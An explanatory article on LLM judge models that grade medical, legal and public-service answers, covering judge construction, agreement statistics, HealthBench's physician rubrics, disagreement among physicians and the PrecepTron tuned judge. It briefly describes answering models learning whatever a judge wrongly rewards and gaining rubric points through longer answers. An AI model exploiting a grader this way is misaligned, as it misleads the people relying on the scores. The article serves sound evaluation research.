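# Judge models for medical, legal and public-service question answering, and how they disagree with experts

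## Judge models and how agreement with experts is measured

A judge model, sometimes called an automated grader, is a large language model that scores or compares answers written by other systems or by people. Since about 2023, judge models have taken over much of the marking that doctors, lawyers, examiners and officials used to do, such as deciding whether a chatbot's advice to a patient is safe, whether an essay on contract law names the right remedy, or whether a reply about a housing benefit matches the agency's rules. The usual way to check a judge model is to compare its grades with those of experts, meaning people qualified to do the grading themselves. This is difficult because different measures of agreement can give very different numbers for the same verdicts, and experts often disagree with one another.

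A multiple-choice exam needs no judge model, since a short script can compare each answer with the key. Free text can't be checked this way, because two good answers to a medical question may share few words, and a dangerous answer may differ from a safe one by a single "not". Older automatic scores such as BLEU (for translation) and ROUGE (for summaries) count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written text, and *Who judges the judges?* (2026) criticizes them for missing the meaning of free-form answers. Often there is also no suitable human-written text to compare with. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six models summarized patient records for which nobody had a perfect summary, so these scores could only compare each summary with the record itself. That comparison lowers the score of even a good summary, because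 a summary is shorter than its source.

The judge receives the question and the answer. It may also receive a rubric (a written list of criteria, often with points attached), a reference answer (a model solution that an authority or expert wrote or approved), or a source text such as a patient's record or a contract. With a rubric, the judge usually returns a series of criterion decisions, each a verdict of "met" or "not met" on one criterion for one answer. Other judges return a score on a scale or a label such as "unsafe". In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one.

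In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers can sway the verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. The small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time they reran it, yet it favored one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would stay near 50%. Consistency across reruns is therefore little evidence that a judge's verdicts are right.

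### Building a judge

The simplest kind is the prompted judge, a general-purpose model that grades by following instructions, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). The instructions usually contain the rubric and sometimes a few graded examples. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found prompting in 132. Prompting is cheap, and anyone can change the criteria by editing text, but small changes in wording can also change the grades. In one study they reviewed, an "ExaminerGPT" for medical students marked leniently until it was explicitly told to mark more strictly.

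A trained judge is an existing model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of expert verdicts. Each example consists of a question, an answer and the expert's verdict, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that verdict more probable as the output. Expert verdicts are scarce, and some projects use very few. For example, PrecepTron's developers fine-tuned it on a small set of physician scores.

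Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. The tuned model replaces each adapted weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16 (the width of B), training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

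In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, grades many answers, and a smaller model learns to reproduce those grades. A hospital can then run the smaller model as a judge on its own machines, without sending patient data elsewhere. But the smaller model also learns the teacher's mistakes unless someone filters them out.

In *Beyond Correctness*, De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) compared several of these routes on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, using LoRA throughout. They took medical answers with known solutions and introduced errors automatically, for instance by deleting part of an extract or changing a number in a calculation, so they knew which answer in each pair was better without asking a clinician. They trained one version of the judge on about 48,000 gradings by Claude Opus 4.6, keeping only those that matched the known solution. They trained another by reinforcement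 learning, which made correct verdicts more likely. The best version went through both stages in that order and picked the better answer in 81% of pairs. Reinforcement learning alone left the model six points worse than no training. Large prompted models still scored higher on average, mostly because they were much better on exam-style questions. These results measure agreement with computed labels, so they don't show how well the tuned judge would agree with physicians.

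A reward model is a judge whose scores are used to train another model. The answering model produces several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This makes the judge's errors more harmful, because the answering model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found only three such uses among 49 healthcare studies. They consider blind spots shared by the judge and the answering model most dangerous when the judge is used this way.

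Finally, several judges can grade the same answer and vote. One reason to use a panel is that single judges differ so much. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges from different companies grade 200 outputs per measure. Their agreement on factual correctness, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of the kappa statistic explained below), was 0.68 for question answering and 0.55 for summaries. The conventional minimum is 0.67. When agreement is this low, a system's score depends partly on which judge the benchmark's designers chose.

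How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, as Li, Akhtar and colleagues assume for models from one family, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time, a small gain for running three times as many judges. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) also points out that each added judge multiplies the number of vote patterns that developers have to calibrate against human verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts, three judges produce 8 patterns and five produce 32, so a project with a few hundred expert labels may do better with a small panel.

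### Where official sources enter

An official source is a document with authority over a question in medicine, law or public administration, such as a statute, court decision, clinical guideline or government page. Papers often describe their grading as "grounded" in official sources, but the word can mean at least four different things.

In their review, Li, Li and colleagues count retrieval as a judging technique only when the retrieved text goes to the judge itself, and only 6 of the 134 studies met that condition. For example, a system that answers questions about contesting a refused benefit might search an agency page on deadlines before it writes. The page improves the system's answers but does not help the judge grade them, so this use of retrieval would not count.

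The rubric or reference answer may instead be based on the page. For example, a lawyer reads the page and writes the criterion "states that the claimant has one month to appeal". The judge then only has to recognize that statement in an answer and needs no legal knowledge on this point. However, the criterion becomes outdated when the agency changes the deadline.

The judge can instead receive the page as evidence while it grades. One study in the review by Li, Li and colleagues gave its judge a medical board's reference ranges for laboratory values so that the judge could check a diagnosis against them. Such evidence is easier to keep current than a rubric, but Li, Akhtar and colleagues found only one study in 49 that updated its judge's knowledge in real time. Evidence also requires more of the judge than a rubric does, because the judge has to find the relevant passage and apply it to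 the case.

The last role is to settle disputes. When two experts disagree about the deadline, or an expert disagrees with the judge, someone can open the page and see who is right. This works for deadlines and for many points of law. It works less well in medicine, where the guideline may not cover a patient with several illnesses. For such cases, Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend structured discussion among the experts instead of a majority vote, and reporting any disagreement that remains as real clinical uncertainty.

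These roles can combine, but a high score is less trustworthy when the answering system and the judge use the same page. The score then shows only that the answer follows the page, and if the page is out of date, both will be wrong while agreeing closely.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose an expert and a judge each make the same 100 criterion decisions, with these results.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
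| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert: met | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Expert: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of decisions on which the judge model and the expert give the same verdict. Here that is 75 + 10 out of 100, or 0.85.

This sounds good until one considers a judge that says "met" every time without reading anything. It would agree with the expert on 80 of the 100 decisions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

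κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned verdicts at random while keeping their overall rates of "met". The expert marks 80% of decisions "met" and the judge marks 85%, so by chance they would agree on "met" in 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of decisions and on "not met" in 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. That makes pₑ 0.71, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the judge that always marks "met" would score 0. When grades run along a scale, weighted kappa counts large gaps more heavily than small ones.

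Macro F1 also addresses this problem. An F1 score for one verdict combines how often the expert agrees when the judge gives that verdict with how many of the expert's verdicts of that kind the judge finds. It is twice the number of shared verdicts of that kind, divided by that doubled number plus all the disagreements. This gives 150 / 165, or 0.91, for "met" and 20 / 35, or 0.57, for "not met". Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.74, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses this measure.

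The table also separates two kinds of mistake. The 10 decisions in which the judge marks a criterion "met" and the expert does not are lenient errors, and the 5 in the other direction are strict errors. The expert found 20 failures among the 100 decisions, and the judge missed half of them. When the criterion is about patient safety, this miss rate may matter most, but none of the three summary measures shows it directly.

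Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. With the same 15 disagreements, kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.70 if the expert says "met" on 50 decisions instead of 80, while percent agreement stays at 0.85. Kappas from two tasks with very different failure rates are therefore not strictly comparable. Percent agreement alone is still a worse measure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes judges that label nearly everything "safe", so their labels mostly match without showing any useful agreement.

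Real figures are similar to the invented ones. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, compared a judge with two human reviewers on 200 criterion decisions. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% (kappa 0.82). The judge agreed with one of them on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87% (kappa 0.64), and its errors were mostly lenient. Norman and colleagues found a wider gap between percentage agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably comes from how they handled ties, since their percentages leave out pairs that the human graders called even. With two evenly balanced labels, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70.

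An overall kappa can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas against a human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

For numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from who graded them. Suppose an expert gives five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points out of ten, and the judge gives each answer two points more. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the order and spacing are the same. The intraclass correlation, in the version that counts such offsets, is about 0.56. The offset does no harm if the aim is to rank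 five systems, but it matters a great deal if the pass mark is seven points, because the expert passes one answer and the judge passes three.

### What the healthcare studies report

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on judge models. Li, Li and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Of the 134 they kept, 7 date from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 studies (67%), Google's in 35 and Anthropic's in 27, and many studies used more than one company's models. GPT-4o appears in 34. Eighteen studies combined several judgments into one, ten fine-tuned a judge and five used distillation.

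Far fewer supply a figure for agreement with experts that one can compare across studies. The review assembles results on three measures.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

The rows cover at most 36 of the 134 studies, because a study may appear in more than one row. Other studies report accuracy, F1 or win rates, so this total does not include every study that checked its judge against people. In the smaller review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 36 of the 49 studies involved human evaluators in some way, with a median of three evaluators.

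The spread in the table depends partly on the task. Judges did well when the question was narrow and the rubric explicit, as in checking single factual statements in hospital notes (0.89 agreement), and worse on counseling replies (0.73). The kappa range also slightly overstates how well the judges perform. It includes 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.6 on checking medical concepts, but the same judge fell to 0.24 once the researchers had altered the concepts, which is closer to the situation where a judge would need to notice a problem.

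The same judge model can have very different agreement rates depending on how its choices are compared with those of experts. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), GPT-4 and four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries of medical texts, choosing the better summary or declaring a tie. GPT-4's choice matched at least one expert on 83% of pairs. It matched the majority of the experts on about 51%, and individual experts on between 37% and 51%.

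The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because the experts often disagreed. They chose among three verdicts, and their choices on a single pair frequently included two or all three. All four experts agreed on 19% of pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. Given those rates, a judge choosing verdicts at random would match at least one expert on between 60% and 76% of pairs, and the majority verdict on 33%. Both 0.83 and 0.51 are therefore better than chance, but quoting "83% agreement with experts" without explaining that a match with any one expert counts would badly mislead a hospital that wanted to replace its reviewers.

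A score of 0.51 is not simply a failing grade, because the four experts agreed little among themselves. Kappa between pairs of experts averaged between 0.04 and 0.24 across the five sets of texts, and the low end is barely above chance. No judge could have agreed closely with all four. This is why Li, Akhtar and colleagues want studies to report expert–expert agreement before judge–expert agreement. In MedHELM, a medical benchmark they cite, a panel of judge models reached an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, slightly higher than the 0.43 the clinicians reached with each other.

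The choice of expert can decide whether a judge counts as lenient or strict. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off part of a patient's last message and asked whether the AI's reply showed suitable caution about what was missing. Two independent clinicians graded 50 replies. One found suitable caution in 52% and the other in 70%. Four judge models from different companies found it in 66% to 84%. All four were lenient by the first clinician's standard, but at least one was slightly strict by the second's. The judges also agreed with one another (0.65 on a version of kappa for several graders, over a larger set of replies) more than any of them agreed with a consensus of the human graders (0.20 to 0.43). A vote among the four would therefore have kept most of the leniency.

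Fine-tuning does not remove this difficulty, because someone still has to choose whose verdicts to train on. *JudgeProfile* (2026) argues that developers should state which qualities a judge should prioritize and how it should resolve conflicts between them, as well as which answers people preferred. A judge tuned to Afrasyab's first clinician would hold back many replies that the second would have let through, and its agreement score would be high or low depending on which clinician checked it.

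## How HealthBench grades medical answers with physicians' criteria

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and many later medical benchmarks have copied its method. It contains 5,000 conversations between an AI model and a patient or health worker, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. OpenAI produced the conversations partly with AI and partly by having people try to provoke bad answers. Physicians wrote the grading criteria, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, is prompted to judge whether an answer meets each one. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practiced in a total of 60 countries took part, and the benchmark has 48,562 different criteria.

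The judge model receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time. It is not given guidelines or a reference answer, so official sources affect its verdicts only through the criteria the physicians wrote. Those criteria are based on the physicians' judgment, though some critics would prefer to base them on clinical guidelines.

### From verdicts to a score

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and never 0. Criteria with positive points describe things a good answer should contain, and criteria with negative points describe mistakes. The score for conversation i is

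sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ / Σⱼ max(wᵢⱼ, 0)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion "met" and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the most points an answer could earn. The score for a single conversation can be negative (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). The overall score is the average across conversations, with a negative average counted as 0.

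Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the benchmark, illustrates the method with a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks what she should know before starting insulin. Suppose an answer gets these verdicts.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | met | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | met | 7 |
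| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | not met | 0 |
| Recommends asking a clinician about doses | 4 | met | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | met | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 | not met | 0 |

The answer earns 8 of 22 possible points, or 0.36. If the judge had missed the invented information, the score would have been 16/22, or 0.73. A mistake on the last criterion would have changed the score by only 0.09.

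Marking either of the last two criteria as "met" lowers the answer's score. A judge that marks criteria as met too readily is therefore too lenient on the first four and too strict on the last two, and these errors can partly cancel out in the total.

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly will produce bad grades if the criteria are faulty. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan. More than a third of the problems they fixed during quality control came from the original criteria. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid instructions. In another conversation, one criterion awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and another deducted 10 for the same thing.

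Other criteria were right only in the country they came from. One conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, had a criterion worth 9 points for telling the user to call Brazil's emergency numbers. After the conversation was machine-translated into Japanese, none of 54 answers from 18 models met this criterion, mostly because they correctly gave Japan's number, 119. When the criterion was changed to require 119, 48 of the same 54 answers met it.

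### Checking the judge against physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on 34 "consensus" criteria, which describe important behavior in general terms and apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the resulting data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, an answer and a criterion. In 94.1% of cases exactly two physicians gave a verdict, and in the rest up to five did. The physicians marked the criterion "met" 77% of the time.

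GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. For a baseline, the benchmark's code compares each physician's verdicts with those of the other physicians on the same cases. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026), which repeated the check with a different judge, gives 0.672 for the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas note that the physicians' score ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the conversation's theme.

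The physicians gave the same verdict on 77.5% of cases, but their macro F1 was only 0.67, mostly because "met" is much more common than "not met". If every case had two physicians, the published rates imply that both said "met" on about 66% of cases, both said "not met" on about 12%, and they split on 22.5%. That gives an F1 of 0.85 for "met" but only 0.51 for "not met", because when one physician says "not met", the other agrees only about half the time. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.68, and Cohen's kappa for the same figures is about 0.36.

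The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1's judgments matched doctors' about as well as different doctors' judgments matched each other. This is accurate for single verdicts on consensus criteria, where GPT-4.1 matches one physician's verdict about as well as a second physician would.

These results do not show that GPT-4.1 could replace a panel of physicians, who could discuss a case and correct each other's mistakes. Physicians' differing biases also tend to average out over thousands of verdicts, while any bias in GPT-4.1 affects every answer it grades. The macro F1 does not weight criteria by their points, so missing an invented drug dose counts no more than missing some jargon. The most serious limit is that the check covers only 34 criteria, while nearly all of the other 48,000 or so each apply to a single conversation.

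### Why the physicians disagreed

OpenAI attributed the disagreement to a mixture of causes, including ambiguous criteria and physicians' differing tolerance for risk. In February 2026 Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much each kind of cause contributes. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted a model in which each verdict is the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion and a remainder. They then divided up the variance of the verdicts:

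| Source | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The first row means that the physicians were about equally lenient overall. This is well supported because the average physician gave more than 300 verdicts. Seven physicians stood out, but removing their verdicts lowered the rate of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The disagreement in HealthBench is therefore unlike that between Afrasyab's two clinicians, one of whom was clearly stricter.

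The second row shows that some criteria are harder to meet than others. Knowing the criterion helps much less in predicting whether physicians will disagree. It explains between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remainder to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to each physician's inconsistency from day to day. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no term for the case. If two physicians both pass one answer and both fail another, they agree completely, but the difference between the answers is still counted in the remainder. The split rate allows a rough correction. Two verdicts that differ have a variance of 0.5, and physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11. The remainder is 0.148, so roughly a quarter of it reflects differences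 between answers on which physicians agree.

The features tested mostly failed to predict which cases would produce disagreement. Disagreement did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties. Criteria that called for a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. Simple features such as answer length predicted disagreement only a little better than guessing (0.58, where guessing scores 0.5), and a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing (0.485).

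Disagreement among physicians did vary with the quality of the answer. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" verdicts and found an inverted U, with physicians agreeing on clearly good and clearly bad answers and splitting on those in between. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where quality was above 0.94 and on 38.5% where it was below 0.5. Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, because physicians can't often disagree about answers that nearly always pass. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the verdict in question before measuring quality, the relationship remained but explained 3.0% of the variation instead of 8.3%.

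In a separate process, physicians labeled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Some involved uncertainty that more information could remove, for example because context was missing or the question was ambiguous. Others involved only uncertainty that medicine cannot yet resolve.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split | Odds of a split, relative to none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
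| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

True medical ambiguity had no detectable effect on how often physicians disagreed, possibly because they can easily agree that an answer should admit when the evidence is unsettled. But when a patient leaves out something important, one physician may expect the model to ask about it while another accepts a general answer. A second set of labels also showed more disagreement when context was missing, with physicians split on 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of those that had it.

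### Is the ceiling structural?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural". They attribute GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 more to disagreement among physicians than to a weakness in the judge. They also think better criteria would do little to change this, but their data do not establish these conclusions.

Disagreement among physicians limits the judge's score, but the limit is much higher than GPT-4.1's 0.709. With two physicians per case and the published rates, a judge that always matches the physicians when they agree and chooses "not met" when they split would reach a macro F1 of about 0.86. Another physician scores only about 0.67 because physicians also depart from verdicts on which their colleagues would agree. GPT-4.1 does the same, and a better judge could avoid this part of its shortfall.

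Two verdicts per case are also too few to show whether physicians disagree because individuals make mistakes or because the profession is divided. If every case had a right verdict and each physician independently missed it 13% of the time, two physicians would split on about 22.5% of cases, as they do here, but a majority of five would be wrong on only about 2%. If instead the profession were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest, two physicians would again split on 22.5%, but adding more physicians would not settle the divided cases. Only the second kind of disagreement would be "structural". To tell the two apart, researchers would need more physicians per case or the same physicians grading the same cases twice, and nobody did either. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge both gaps and call repeat grading the top priority.

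The small shares of explained variation are also weak evidence. Each case yields a single outcome, split or not, which depends largely on chance even when the underlying risks differ greatly between cases. If half of all cases had a 5% risk of splitting and the other half 40%, knowing which half a case was in would explain only about 18% of the variation. Missing context explains 3.4% by a similar measure. But if the cases with missing context had split at the same rate as those without uncertainty, the total number of splits in that sample would have fallen by about 31%. That would be a large gain from asking clearer questions, though it assumes that missing context causes the extra splits, which the data cannot prove.

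Some evidence from Japan suggests that discussion can settle many disagreements. For JHealthBench-L, two physicians judged whether answers met the criteria for each conversation. They agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51, and a group including physicians then resolved their differences. Hisada and colleagues compared nine judge configurations with the resolved verdicts. Balanced F1 scores, which like macro F1 weight both verdicts equally, ranged from 0.795 to 0.851. The highest score came from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, run without a reasoning step.

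All nine judges beat the 0.756 that the physicians scored against each other. But the comparison is uneven, because the judges were scored against resolved verdicts and the physicians against individual colleagues. When two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no question, the resolved verdict must match one of them. Each physician therefore matched the resolved verdicts about 88% of the time on average, slightly better than the best judge. This second comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the resolved set. The best judges seem to come close to one physician's accuracy here, but they have not clearly exceeded it.

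### What happens when the judge changes

Many developers run HealthBench with another judge, often because it is cheaper or can run on their own machines. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, who build openly documented medical models at the Swiss university EPFL, used Google's Gemma-4-31B. To see how their scores compared with published ones, they also graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which already had published results from OpenAI with GPT-4.1 as judge. HealthBench's "Hard" subset contains 1,000 difficult conversations, and "Consensus" uses only the 34 consensus criteria.

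| Judge | Full score (%) | Hard (%) | Consensus (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers, so the 9.4-point difference between their full scores comes from the judge alone. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is a little less clean because OpenAI generated its own answers, using the same model at the same reasoning effort. Different answers are unlikely to explain the gap, though, since GPT-4.1 gave gpt-oss-120b only 57.6% even when the model reasoned at high effort. OpenAI reported a score 2.2 points higher, 59.8%, for its o3 model, and replacing the judge moved the score by three times that difference.

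Gemma also passed the check against physicians. Its macro F1 on the consensus criteria was 0.698, close to GPT-4.1's 0.709 and above the physicians' 0.672. Despite these similar results, the two judges give different scores, because Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and more lenient on the criteria written for single conversations. The check leaves out the single-conversation criteria, so these results don't show which judge is closer to physicians on them. Subtracting a constant would not correct the gap between the judges' scores, because the gap differs by type of criterion.

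A weaker judge may also make models look more alike. Inspect Evals used the small model gpt-4o-mini as its judge on 250 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 17 points in OpenAI's results (0.52 to 0.35), but by only 8 points with gpt-4o-mini as judge (0.466 to 0.387). The small sample and a newer version of Gemini account for some of the difference. The maintainers had tested how well three judges agreed with physicians, found no significant difference between them and kept gpt-4o-mini.

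When Hisada and colleagues had their main judge model grade the same answers twice on the same criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. This noise has little effect on an average over thousands of verdicts, but it matters more for a decision about a single answer.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI published *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a version for clinicians' own work, such as consulting on a case, writing documents and searching the medical literature. OpenAI chose its 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates, favoring those that were difficult for its recent models. In about a third of the tasks, physicians were trying to make the model fail.

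The rubrics went through more review than the earlier ones. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, describes three phases. One physician writes the conversation and its criteria, another reviews them independently, and a final adjudication resolves ambiguities. At least three physicians handle each task. This should catch contradictions like the one over stopping a medication, which Hisada and colleagues attribute to several physicians writing criteria that nobody reconciled.

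The judge is also new, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. OpenMFM describes it as more capable than the earlier judge, but a more capable model does not necessarily agree more with physicians. The 0.709 figure measures GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on the 34 consensus criteria, so it does not show how well a different judge would agree with them on other criteria. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) argues that clinical benchmarks should report results from several judges and, ideally, include a set of answers graded by clinicians.

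HealthBench Professional also adjusts scores for length. A long answer has more chances to meet criteria, and 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, so models can gain points by writing more. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjustment as

s_len = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

where s is the rubric score, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters and c is 2.94 × 10⁻⁵. On a scale of 100, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a shorter answer gains at the same rate.

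Adjusting for length can change which model ranks first. In the KMed report, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment but trailed by 57.8 to 59.1 afterward, because Claude's answers averaged roughly 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied the same rate to the original HealthBench and found that about half of their models' gains disappeared. Their largest model's improvement over its starting point fell from 10.0 points to 4.6.

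Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for the company behind the medical system MDIA, responded to the formula by telling MDIA to write more briefly. Its average answer length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Its score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as judge and fell from 67.7 to 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They take this as a sign that the two judges weigh length and content differently.

A simpler explanation may be that the Gemini scores leave out the length adjustment. The formula alone should have raised the shorter answers' scores by about 4.7 points, so under GPT-5.4 they must have lost about 3.6 points on the criteria. Without the penalty, GPT-5.4's scores would be roughly 68.7 before the change and 65.0 after it, close to Gemini's 67.7 and 65.9. If so, the two judges' scores largely agree that the shorter answers met fewer criteria, and the formula turned that loss into a gain under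 GPT-5.4. Clinicians may still prefer the shorter answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco propose that clinicians test how length relates to quality, and that references and supplementary material be exempt from the penalty when they make an answer easier to check.

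## How PrecepTron was tuned on a few physician scores

HealthBench relies on a prompted judge, and its scores shift by several points when another model does the grading. One remedy is to train a judge to grade as a chosen group of physicians would. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) did this with PrecepTron in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, and released the model, the code and most of the data. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital can run privately on a single 80 GB graphics card. PrecepTron learned from physicians' scores for whole answers, while the judge for ClinConsensus, another medical benchmark, learned from their decisions on individual criteria.

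### The physicians' scores

GRAND-ROUNDS, the data set behind PrecepTron, contains 9,217 scores by 11 physicians, mostly from seven published studies. The physicians graded answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Buckley and colleagues used five tasks to train and test judges.

| Task | What the answer contains | Scale | Held-out answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEJM conferences | Possible diagnoses for difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Bond, 0–5 | 669 |
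| Landmark | Diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and next steps | 19 points | 185 |
| Grey Matters | Decisions about how to manage a patient | A checklist for each question | 258 |
| NEJM Healer | A written assessment of a virtual patient | R-IDEA, 10 points | 248 |
| Emergency room | Possible diagnoses for real patients at a Boston hospital | Bond, 0–5 | 719 |

The Bond scale grades a list of possible diagnoses. *Performance of the Large Language Models in African rheumatology* describes it as giving 5 if the list includes the actual diagnosis, 4 for a very close suggestion, 3 for a rough but useful one, 2 for a related one that is unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing in the list is relevant. There is no score of 1. R-IDEA grades a note on its patient summary, list of diagnoses, and explanations of the leading diagnosis and the alternatives. The Landmark rubric comes from *Large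 Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). At most 2 of its 19 points are for the final diagnosis, and most of the others are for evidence and next steps.

For the NEJM cases, the standard is the published diagnosis. For the emergency patients, it is the diagnosis two physicians agreed on after reading the whole medical record, including later visits. According to *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, experts wrote the Grey Matters checklists through a Delphi process, in which a group rates and revises proposals over several rounds. The grading does not use clinical guidelines directly.

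The main measure of agreement, which Buckley and colleagues call accuracy, allows small differences between scores. A judge's score counts as correct if it is within one point of the physicians' score on the Bond scale. On the other tasks, the difference can be up to 10% of the maximum score. The emergency answers come from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), in which two physician graders gave identical scores to only 54% of them. By the accuracy measure, the physicians agree on 88% of the held-out emergency answers.

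On the NEJM cases, a judge could do well by this measure without reading the answers. Brodeur and colleagues found that 97.9% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview deserved at least a 3, so a judge that gave every answer a 4 would be within one point on that same 97.9%. GRAND-ROUNDS also includes answers from weaker models, which would lower that figure, but the average physician score for its NEJM answers is still 88% of the maximum.

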